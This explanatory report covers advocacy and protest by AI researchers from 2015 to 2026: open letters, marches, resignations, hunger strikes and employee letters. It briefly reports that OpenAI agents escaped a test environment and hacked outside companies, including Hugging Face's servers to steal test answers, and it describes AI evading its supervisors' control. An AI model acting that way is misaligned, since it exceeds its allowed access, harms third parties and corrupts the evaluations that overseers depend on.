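# Public Advocacy and Protest by AI Researchers

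## What counts as visible activism, and who are the researchers?

Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) think that more advanced AI could end in catastrophe, and since 2023 a number of them have campaigned publicly about this. They have signed open letters, given interviews, founded campaign groups, resigned with a warning and marched on the offices of frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Visible activism is the part of this campaigning that is meant both to be seen and to put pressure on a company or government. Signing someone else's text does not quite meet this definition, but it is a useful comparison. Private lobbying does not meet it either, even when the lobbyist and the marchers want the same thing.

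### What they fear and what they ask for

The central fear is loss of control. An AI system can end up with goals or habits its developers never intended, which researchers call misalignment, and the mismatch may stay hidden until somebody gives the system more freedom or ability. Misalignment is mostly a nuisance in a chatbot, but if a system can outwit the people supervising it, they may be unable to correct it or switch it off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, lists misuse by malicious actors and geopolitical instability as dangers alongside human extinction. The term "existential risk" usually covers both extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

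People inside the companies also hold these views. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to get AI systems to do what their developers intend. In September 2026 he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

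The terms superintelligence and recursive self-improvement (RSI) come up constantly. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". RSI is AI designing and training its own successors, with each generation possibly building the next one faster than people could. AI already does part of this work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

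The campaigners' demands differ more than is clear from their placards. A pause is a halt in training more capable models, for a set time or until certain conditions are met. In the best-known version, the Future of Life Institute called in March 2023 for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

A conditional pause is a promise by one company to stop if every other major developer credibly does the same. The novelist Robin Sloan joined a march for this demand because it was an actual objective that "could conceivably be met". The condition addresses the standard objection to a pause, that a company stopping alone gives the lead to a less careful rival. It also requires nothing of a company until all the others stop. The promise therefore depends heavily on verification, since no company can judge whether its rivals have credibly stopped without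 some way of checking what they are training.

A ban forbids a kind of AI outright. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence would last until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Those conditions make the ban resemble a pause with no end date, but the two differ in what they target. The 2023 pause proposal would have stopped the next round of training at once, while a ban on superintelligence would leave today's models, and perhaps their next few successors, alone until someone decides that superintelligence is near. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would draw the line much earlier, halting dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to current, safe applications.

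### From a signature to a hunger strike

Signing an open letter is the least risky form of visible activism. On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, if that becomes necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By early August there were 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026). A junior employee risks little by signing a letter that the boss has also signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text, as the blogger Zvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

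Researchers who speak to the press give individual opinions under their own names. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to let AI systems improve themselves and "fully hand over the controls if the system isn't clearly aligned".

Krueger has also done campaign work, as founder of the non-profit Evitable. Organising a campaign takes months, compared with an hour for an interview. In Evitable's appeal for donations, he and his colleagues wrote that the project could backfire, for example by damaging their own reputations and that of the wider AI safety community.

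Marching takes less time but requires being physically present in the street. On 21 March 2026, nearly 200 people, including researchers and academics, walked from Anthropic's San Francisco office to those of OpenAI and xAI, according to exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026). The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, later named three of the speakers in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026): Krueger, the Berkeley professor Will Fithian, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence.

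Resigning in public is a form of activism that requires giving up a job. Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, when he quit in early September 2026 and posted that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

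The most drastic forms of visible activism are civil disobedience and hunger strikes. Civil disobedience is deliberate, public and non-violent law-breaking meant to change law or policy. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, San Francisco police arrested four demonstrators for blocking the front doors of its headquarters. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, identified one of them as Guido Reichstadter, an activist and co-founder of the group Stop AI. A hunger strike breaks no law but physically harms the person fasting. Davis (2026) reported in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that, four days after the arrests, a protester going by the name Elliot Callender began one outside the same building and demanded that Anthropic "stop doing RSI".

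This ordering is rough, because the risk depends on who is acting. A tenured professor at a Saturday march probably risks less than an employee who publicly agrees with a departing colleague online. Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, both did this when they endorsed Coxon's warning. Marks added that he was speaking only for himself.

### Who counts as a researcher

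This report counts someone as a researcher if there is evidence of a research post or published work. It calls everyone else an activist, campaigner or organiser. The distinction matters because the crowds are mixed, and "AI researchers are protesting" is a much stronger claim than "people are protesting about AI". Before the San Francisco march of July 2026, Trazzi passed on the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from AI safety circles and half from the kind of groups that oppose data centres.

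Some of the researchers are academics, such as Krueger, Fithian and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton. Bengio and Hinton both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Company employees such as Hubinger and Marks have inside knowledge of the newest models but depend on the developers for a salary. Former employees such as Coxon and Gretchen Krueger still have inside knowledge but no longer draw that salary. Gretchen Krueger, David's sister, used to work at OpenAI, is now affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and volunteers for Evitable. Researchers at non-profits, such as Soares and the MIRI team behind the proposed treaty, have employers who already share their conclusions, so taking a public stand carries little professional risk for them.

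Students are the hardest to classify, since many don't yet have a research post or a paper. Connor Leahy was still a student in 2019 when he set out to train a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-2 in his dormitory room. He later co-founded the open-source research group EleutherAI and co-wrote papers on language models, so he counts as a researcher, although he now works as a campaign director. Max Winga moved into campaigning earlier in his career, dropping his plans for technical work just after college to do public education and outreach, according to CryptoSlate's *‘People deserve to know this threat is coming’*.

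The same person can belong to two of these categories. Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, appears both as a professor and as Evitable's chief executive. When he speaks at a rally, he is both an academic with a research record and the head of an organisation that needs attention and donations. Readers can reasonably weigh his testimony with both facts in mind.

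### The organisations

Seven groups recur. Two have confusingly similar names: Stop AI blocks doors, and Stop the AI Race holds marches.

- The Future of Life Institute is a US non-profit, dating from 2014, that works against large-scale risks from technology and has published most of the field's famous open letters.
- The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco research and advocacy non-profit that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk, a text that Krueger initiated.
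- PauseAI is an international protest movement that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023. Its organisers chose the pause because "a movement needs one clear, defensible demand", as PauseAI put it.
- Stop AI is an activist group from Oakland, California, dating from 2024, that wants a ban on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with human-level ability across the board) and uses blockades.
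- Stop the AI Race is Trazzi's campaign for a conditional pause.
- ControlAI is a non-profit in Britain and the United States that runs media campaigns, drafts bills and lobbies for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence. Its staff have briefed more than 100 members of Congress and congressional aides since mid-2025, by ControlAI's own count.
- Evitable is Krueger's non-profit for informing and organising the public. It argues for an indefinite pause, for instance through an international agreement to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

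### AI safety and AI ethics

Nearly all of these campaigners come from one of two research communities or borrow its arguments. AI safety researchers work mainly on loss of control and catastrophe, while AI ethics researchers work mainly on existing harms, such as biased decisions, surveillance and poor labour conditions. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), when a system does damage, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, and ethics researchers tend to look for the social inequality that the system has absorbed and spread.

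Roytburg and Miller also describe what each side holds against the other. Critics of AI safety make what they call the distraction argument, that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. Critics of AI ethics reply that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for an engineer to act on. The first complaint surfaced publicly in 2023, when the ethics researchers Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell criticised the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, even though it cited one of their papers. Concern about AI therefore does not always lead to support for a pause. Those who signed the letter also had different reasons. Some feared extinction, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did not share that fear and signed because he worried about AI-generated propaganda and similar risks.

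Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one of the two camps. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between them. The split was less stark when they sorted papers by keywords, since about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both fields. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score about 3,500 papers on how they treat the other community. About 95 percent did not seriously engage with it, and only 32 papers were openly hostile. This suggests that the two communities mostly ignore each other in print and that the public quarrels are unrepresentative.

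### From 2015 to December 2026

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute circulated an open letter on AI safety that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed. In June 2018, after protests by its own employees, Google announced that it would let a military AI contract lapse, a case that *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) records. The pause letter followed in March 2023. That May, the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction, and PauseAI held its first protest, in Brussels. In May 2024 PauseAI held protests in thirteen countries before the AI summit in Seoul. In September 2025 Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic, and Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind in support, as he explained in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*. The *Statement on Superintelligence* came out in October. Events became more frequent in 2026. PauseAI marched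 in London in February, and Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco in March, after Anthropic had removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy. On 4 June Anthropic itself called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In July there was a second San Francisco march, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies, and "Pacing the Frontier" followed. Coxon resigned in September, and on the 17th marchers asked San Francisco's mayor to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* advertised a walkout on 20 October, with Evitable, Stop the AI Race, nurses, climate groups and others as partners. The arrests at Anthropic and Callender's fast came in November.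 *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2 December 2026) described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates believe the danger to be and how open they are to drastic measures.

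## What did open letters and public statements achieve?

An open letter binds nobody, so it can only achieve something by influencing the people who read it. A researcher who worries about losing control of AI but expects her colleagues to laugh can see that a few hundred eminent people share her worry, and she knows that her colleagues have probably seen the list too. Journalists get a story, because a Nobel laureate's signature is more newsworthy than another professor's opinion. A minister or chief executive who already leans towards caution can point to the signatories instead of defending the idea alone.

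Organisers and signers have described roughly this mechanism themselves. The organisers of the May 2023 extinction statement wrote in its preamble that people find it hard to speak up about the gravest dangers and that the statement was meant to make it easier (quoted in DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). The Future of Life Institute wrote that it wanted its 2025 statement to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec's study of why people signed the 2023 pause letter, the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, who signed it, said he thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious".

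### Six texts in eleven years

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was the earliest of the major letters and made the easiest request. It recommended more research on making AI systems do what people want, which hardly anyone in the field had a reason to refuse, since nobody had to give anything up. All three founders of DeepMind signed, as did Hinton, Bengio, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and a prominent absentee from later letters. Four days after the launch, Elon Musk announced $10 million in grants for this research, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. He and dozens of other signatories had met at the Institute's conference in Puerto Rico the week before, so he may well have offered the money before the letter came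 out. Eleven months later, Musk and another signatory, Ilya Sutskever, helped to found OpenAI.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a six-month halt in training that had to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the AI laboratories did not agree to it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent auditors to check compliance. The letter also proposed policies that got far less attention: new regulators for AI, tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

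Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that made no such request. The sentence, quoted in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading developers signed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities and executives from Microsoft also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

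The next statements drew signatories from well beyond computer science. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may do with it. Its signatories include eleven former heads of state and ministers, senior Chinese academics and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. The *Statement on Superintelligence* followed a month later. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the statement's signatories Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pope's adviser on AI.

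The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 grew out of a January meeting in New Orleans. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) sets out a choice between AI that replaces people and AI that they control. Dawn, in *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), counted 34 principles under five headings, including concentration of power and corporate accountability. The most important signatures are from organisations, because unions have members, lobbyists and the option of a strike, which a Nobel laureate does not. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) website displays the logos of 42 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the trade union federation AFL-CIO, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the consumer group Public Citizen, PauseAI, ControlAI and Evitable.

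The launch figures below come from CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), Fortune (2023), Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn That Minimizing 'Risk of Extinction From AI'* and Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI*. The later figures come from the organisers.

| Text | Request | Signatures | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities letter, January 2015 | More research on safe and beneficial AI | Over 70 at launch, later 11,251 | $10 million for research grants |
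| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 1,100 at launch, later 31,810 | No pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No specific action | Over 300 at launch | Public responses from the British and US governments; the Bletchley summit in November |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | An international agreement by the end of 2026 | Over 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations | Deadline of 31 December 2026 |
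| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Over 800 public figures at launch, later 134,015 people | A moratorium still hypothetical in May 2026 |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Human control of AI and accountability for companies | 42 organisations; the count of individuals is hidden | Work with Florida's state agencies on a narrower subject |

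The Future of Life Institute's partnership with Florida covers training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. The institute announced it five days after publishing the declaration, so officials must have been discussing it earlier. The declaration may therefore not have prompted the partnership.

There is also some reason to doubt the signature totals. Struckman and Kupiec put the pause letter's signatures at over 50,000, well above the number on the Institute's page. The early list also included people who had never signed, among them LeCun. The superintelligence statement's website has shown 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of which came from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the Institute's main site has shown nearly twice as many.

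### The price of a signature

David Krueger proposed a single-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023 because he expected it to draw a broader consensus than a letter would. Altman and Bill Gates both signed it in May, though neither had signed the pause letter in March. Altman complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Gates doubted that a pause by one group would solve anything. They may have become more worried in the intervening two months, but a simpler explanation is that the statement committed them to less. Had Altman signed the letter in March, anyone could have checked in September whether OpenAI had paused. Nothing OpenAI did could put him in breach of the May statement, since a company can call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority and still train its next model.

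In 2023, the pause letter collected tens of thousands of signatures, while the vaguer extinction statement had hundreds at its launch. The gap has a lot to do with the sign-up procedure. Anyone could add a name to the pause letter online, while the Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory of the extinction statement by email or personal contact and sought out notable people. The extinction statement's vagueness did help it attract a broader group of signatories among people with something to lose. Fortune reported that two heads of AI companies signed the pause letter, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, but neither firm had a serious rival to GPT-4.

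The later texts fit this pattern. The Global Call for AI Red Lines endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats, though its organisers offer examples, such as keeping AI away from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's security chief Jason Clinton all signed. The superintelligence statement calls for prohibiting something these companies are trying to build, and Hardin's long list of notable signatories includes no executive of a frontier AI company. "Pacing the Frontier", written by employees in 2026, seems to draw on this experience. Zvi attributed its wide support partly to the omission of a full account of the danger and of any demand to slow down immediately.

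A specific request can also lose the support of people who want more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, did not sign the pause letter because he thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt.

Supporters can disagree about what even a fairly definite statement means. In the press release for the superintelligence statement, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "experts want to ban it". The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory quoted in the same release, said: "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Both readings are defensible because the prohibition would lift once scientists agreed on safety, so whether it looks like a ban or a safety standard depends on whether the reader expects them to agree. Bannon and Susan Rice can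 both sign on those terms. A legislator turning the statement into law would have to decide who counts as a scientist, how much agreement makes a consensus and how to measure public support, and each decision might lose part of the coalition.

### Signing a request that you expect to fail

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, studied what the pause letter's signatories believed. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, sending 143 messages in total. Thirty-seven people contributed, and 21 of them gave interviews. The study was a course paper based on a small sample of people who were willing to talk, and the interviewees approved their portrayal in it. It is still unusually good evidence on motives, since most commentary on the letter discussed only Musk and Tegmark.

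Almost no respondents had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe any signatory had expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi of Rice University, who had also signed in 2015, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

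Signatories wanted to reach different audiences. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to slow down. Phillip Isola, an MIT professor and former visiting scientist at OpenAI, blamed competition for the haste, and Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought a pause unlikely because the companies did not trust each other to observe it. Others wanted to reach governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Many wanted the public to notice. Baeza-Yates signed a text he disagreed with because the famous names on it gave it "a potential for public impact", and Vardi valued it as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

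Only a minority of them worried about human extinction. Vardi worried about phishing emails and political polarisation, Isola about weapons, and others about jobs, misinformation or people's emotional attachment to chatbots. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few whose main fear was extinction. He argued that even a 1 percent chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems. *Wired* wrote of the study that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity", a summary that MIT News carried.

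Vardi and Koppel both signed the letter despite their different views, so its 31,810 signatures do not show that 31,810 people wanted a pause, let alone that they feared extinction. The respondents shared a weaker and more believable view, that companies were developing and releasing powerful AI too fast. Signatories also lose bargaining power, because a company that knows they don't expect it to stop has little reason to fear their disappointment when it carries on.

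Six months after the letter, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop companies from working towards models more powerful than GPT-4.

### The objections, and how well the replies hold up

AI ethics researchers were among the first to criticize the pause letter. Timnit Gebru and others called it sensationalist and said it amplified a science-fiction scenario at the expense of existing problems. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made the same charge in a response titled "A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks". When the extinction statement appeared, critics at Human Rights Watch similarly argued that scientists should concentrate on known harms.

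The pause letter did address present harms, so "ignores" is too strong. It lists propaganda and job losses before non-human minds among its worries, and it proposes watermarks and legal liability, which are remedies for present harms. Struckman and Kupiec's respondents mostly shared the critics' priorities. But the critics could have put more emphasis on what the pause would not have covered. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers stressed that they did not want to halt systems already on the market, which are the ones doing damage today. Delaying GPT-4's successor by six months would not help someone whom a biased algorithm has just turned down for a loan.

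Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, defended the extinction statement by listing bias, misinformation and cyberattacks as urgent risks in their own right and saying that societies can manage several risks at once. This is surely correct as a general principle, and the press release contains a similar acknowledgement, but the sentence that people signed does not. It mentions pandemics and nuclear war but not surveillance or working conditions, and its drafters must have known that it would be more widely read than the press release. Later organisers addressed a wider range of concerns. The Global Call for AI Red Lines includes mass surveillance, AI that passes itself off as human and child safety among its examples. Kate Crawford, known for her work on the labour and natural resources behind AI, signed it alongside Hinton and Hendrycks.

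Gebru also complained that some of the loudest warnings came from people who had invested billions in the companies concerned. Musk is an awkward case for defenders of the pause letter. He signed it in March 2023, and by mid-July, when *A.I. experts downplay 'nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords'* (Taylor, 2023) reported on a rival letter, he had launched his own AI developer, xAI. The usual defence of the executives, which Isola and Kuipers also gave to the students, is that someone can sincerely believe a race is dangerous and still see no point in dropping out alone. That defence would be more persuasive if the executives had signed a promise to stop when the others did. The May sentence contained no such promise, so signing it doesn't show whether a chief executive feels trapped in the race or is happy to be in it.

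A more cynical version is that the leaders wanted rules to keep out competitors. A presenter in WNYC's *Tech Leaders Say It's Time to Hit 'Pause' on AI* recalled that the first people she told about the pause letter thought big companies were "trying to get everyone else to stop". She pointed out that most of the signatories were far less famous than Musk and had very different politics. The letter's terms are a better rebuttal, because a ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would have restricted the handful of firms able to do that and left small companies free to catch up. But it would also have kept OpenAI's model at the top for six months, and rich companies can more easily afford compulsory audits. The suspicion is more plausible for the extinction statement, which executives could later cite to support whatever regulation suited them. Matteo Wong made a similar argument in *The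 Atlantic* that June.

The rival letter that Taylor covered came from BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, which gathered more than 1,370 signatures for the view that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity". BCS said that a pause was unrealistic and would help bad actors, but it also wanted strong regulation, international cooperation and licensed professionals. It awards professional qualifications in computing, so its motives invite scrutiny, as do those of the people calling for a pause. Few people now remember the letter, though it had several times as many signatures as the extinction statement had at its launch.

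The 2025 statement on superintelligence drew a different attack. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, warned that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that shortly after the statement came out, the head of Alibaba announced a superintelligence plan with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tried to answer this objection with game theory. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute.

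In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose to race or to pause. The value of winning safely is set at 1, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers. The outcome depends mainly on *C*, the harm from losing control, which both states suffer whoever causes it. If *C* is low and the two are evenly matched, each does best by racing, as the think tank assumed. At higher values, each would rather pause provided that the other does, so the obstacle is trust. If *C* is higher still, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A moratorium can therefore serve a country's own interest. But the argument depends on how large governments believe *C* to be, and Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. On that view, open letters matter mainly because they might change governments'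 estimates of *C*. The think tank was also considering a unilateral halt, whereas the model's hopeful cases mostly require both states to pause.

### What the 2023 texts can take credit for

The pause did not happen. Tegmark told The Guardian that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". Reiner thought the companies had slowed down somewhat, but said it was impossible to know. OpenAI's behaviour doesn't show whether the letter had an effect. Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time", so OpenAI would have gone half a year without a new giant model even if there had been no letter.

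Governments were more responsive, or at least more active. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, claimed to have "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and pointed to a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law. The first claim gives the letter too much credit, because ChatGPT had come out the previous November and GPT-4 only a week before the letter's date, and either would have started a conversation. The European Commission had already proposed its law in 2021. The letter did give journalists a yes-or-no question to put to politicians. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which about 60 percent of the public supported the six-month pause.

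The case for influence is strongest in Britain, where government action followed soon after the extinction statement and closely matched its subject. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, shared the statement online and wrote that "the government is looking very carefully at this". On 7 June 2023, eight days after the statement's release, he announced a summit on AI safety. It met at Bletchley Park in November, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising the potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models.

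Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before the statement, and their joint account of the meeting already mentioned existential threats. The statement cannot have introduced him to the idea, and officials do not plan a summit from scratch in eight days. It more likely made the summit easier to defend, by showing that others shared the three executives' fear. Organisers hope a letter will have this effect, which would be very hard to measure.

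In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 resembled part of the pause letter's neglected list of policy proposals. It required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and computing clusters, which is close to the "oversight and tracking" that the letter had asked for. Specialists were already discussing such tracking, so the letter can be credited with publicising the idea but not with inventing it. The requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

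## What can researchers inside AI companies do, and what does speaking out cost them?

Researchers at an AI company can voice an opinion, as a professor does by signing an open letter, but they can also refuse to do the work, and the company may struggle to find anyone else who can do it.

### Bargaining power and its limits

Demand for skilled AI researchers exceeds supply, so an unhappy one can usually find another job, and managers know it. Researchers also have a fairly coherent culture, so colleagues are more likely to share one person's objection and perhaps resign with her. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, takes both points from earlier work by Haydn Belfield on activism in the AI community. Employees also know things that outsiders don't, such as how an unreleased model behaved in testing. Reis is writing about researchers and engineers,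 not the people who label data or moderate content.

The standard example of success is the 2018 revolt by Google employees over Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands signed a letter asking the chief executive to pull out, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. However, it dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Reis also cites signs that staff at the big companies have lately resisted military work less.

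Maven was a favourable case for the employees because they objected to one contract, which Google could give up without affecting its main business. Researchers who want OpenAI or Anthropic to stop training more capable models are asking the company to stop making its product.

Researchers who speak out also risk more than their salaries. Frontier companies pay them partly in shares, so they lose money if their warnings frighten investors. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026), a proposal for a coordinated work stoppage, notes that a researcher on an H-1B visa who loses her job has 60 days to find a new sponsor. According to an estimate in the proposal, about two thirds of the top AI talent in the United States studied elsewhere, though some now have citizenship or permanent residence.

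Companies may also be able to replace researchers with AI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". If AI systems take over more of the research, which is the development that worries these employees most, a company could more easily do without them and ignore their concerns.

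### The right to warn

Employees have fought harder to change confidentiality rules than any other limit on speaking out. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It opens with the risks of AI, from worsening inequality to human extinction, but focuses on who may talk about them. The signatories argued that, without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves.

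They wanted companies to stop forbidding criticism over risks and to support "a culture of open criticism", as The Hill reported. They also wanted companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the thirteen withheld their names.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) counted eleven signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and complained that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The complaint is fair, but if the agreements were as broad as the signatories claimed, they couldn't give those details. Readers can't tell whether a signatory is bound by a gagging clause or just has little to report.

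The law offered researchers limited help. American whistleblower rules mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and it was legal to train a model that might one day escape control. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it doesn't cover posts on X.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. The total reached 1,224 a day later and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

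In a short text, the signatories wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but didn't specify the tools. Nolan reported that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that could be used to verify a slowdown and hold every developer to the same rules.

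Nobody who signed was asking for a pause now. The letter asks only for the option, so people with different views on pausing could sign it. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Zvi's selection of the comments that some signatories left beside their names shows more varied views. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. His colleague Leo Gao thought survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause.

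The signatories were unusually senior for an employee letter. Besides Anthropic's chief executive, they included its co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, also signed. Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the only company Zvi found conspicuously missing.

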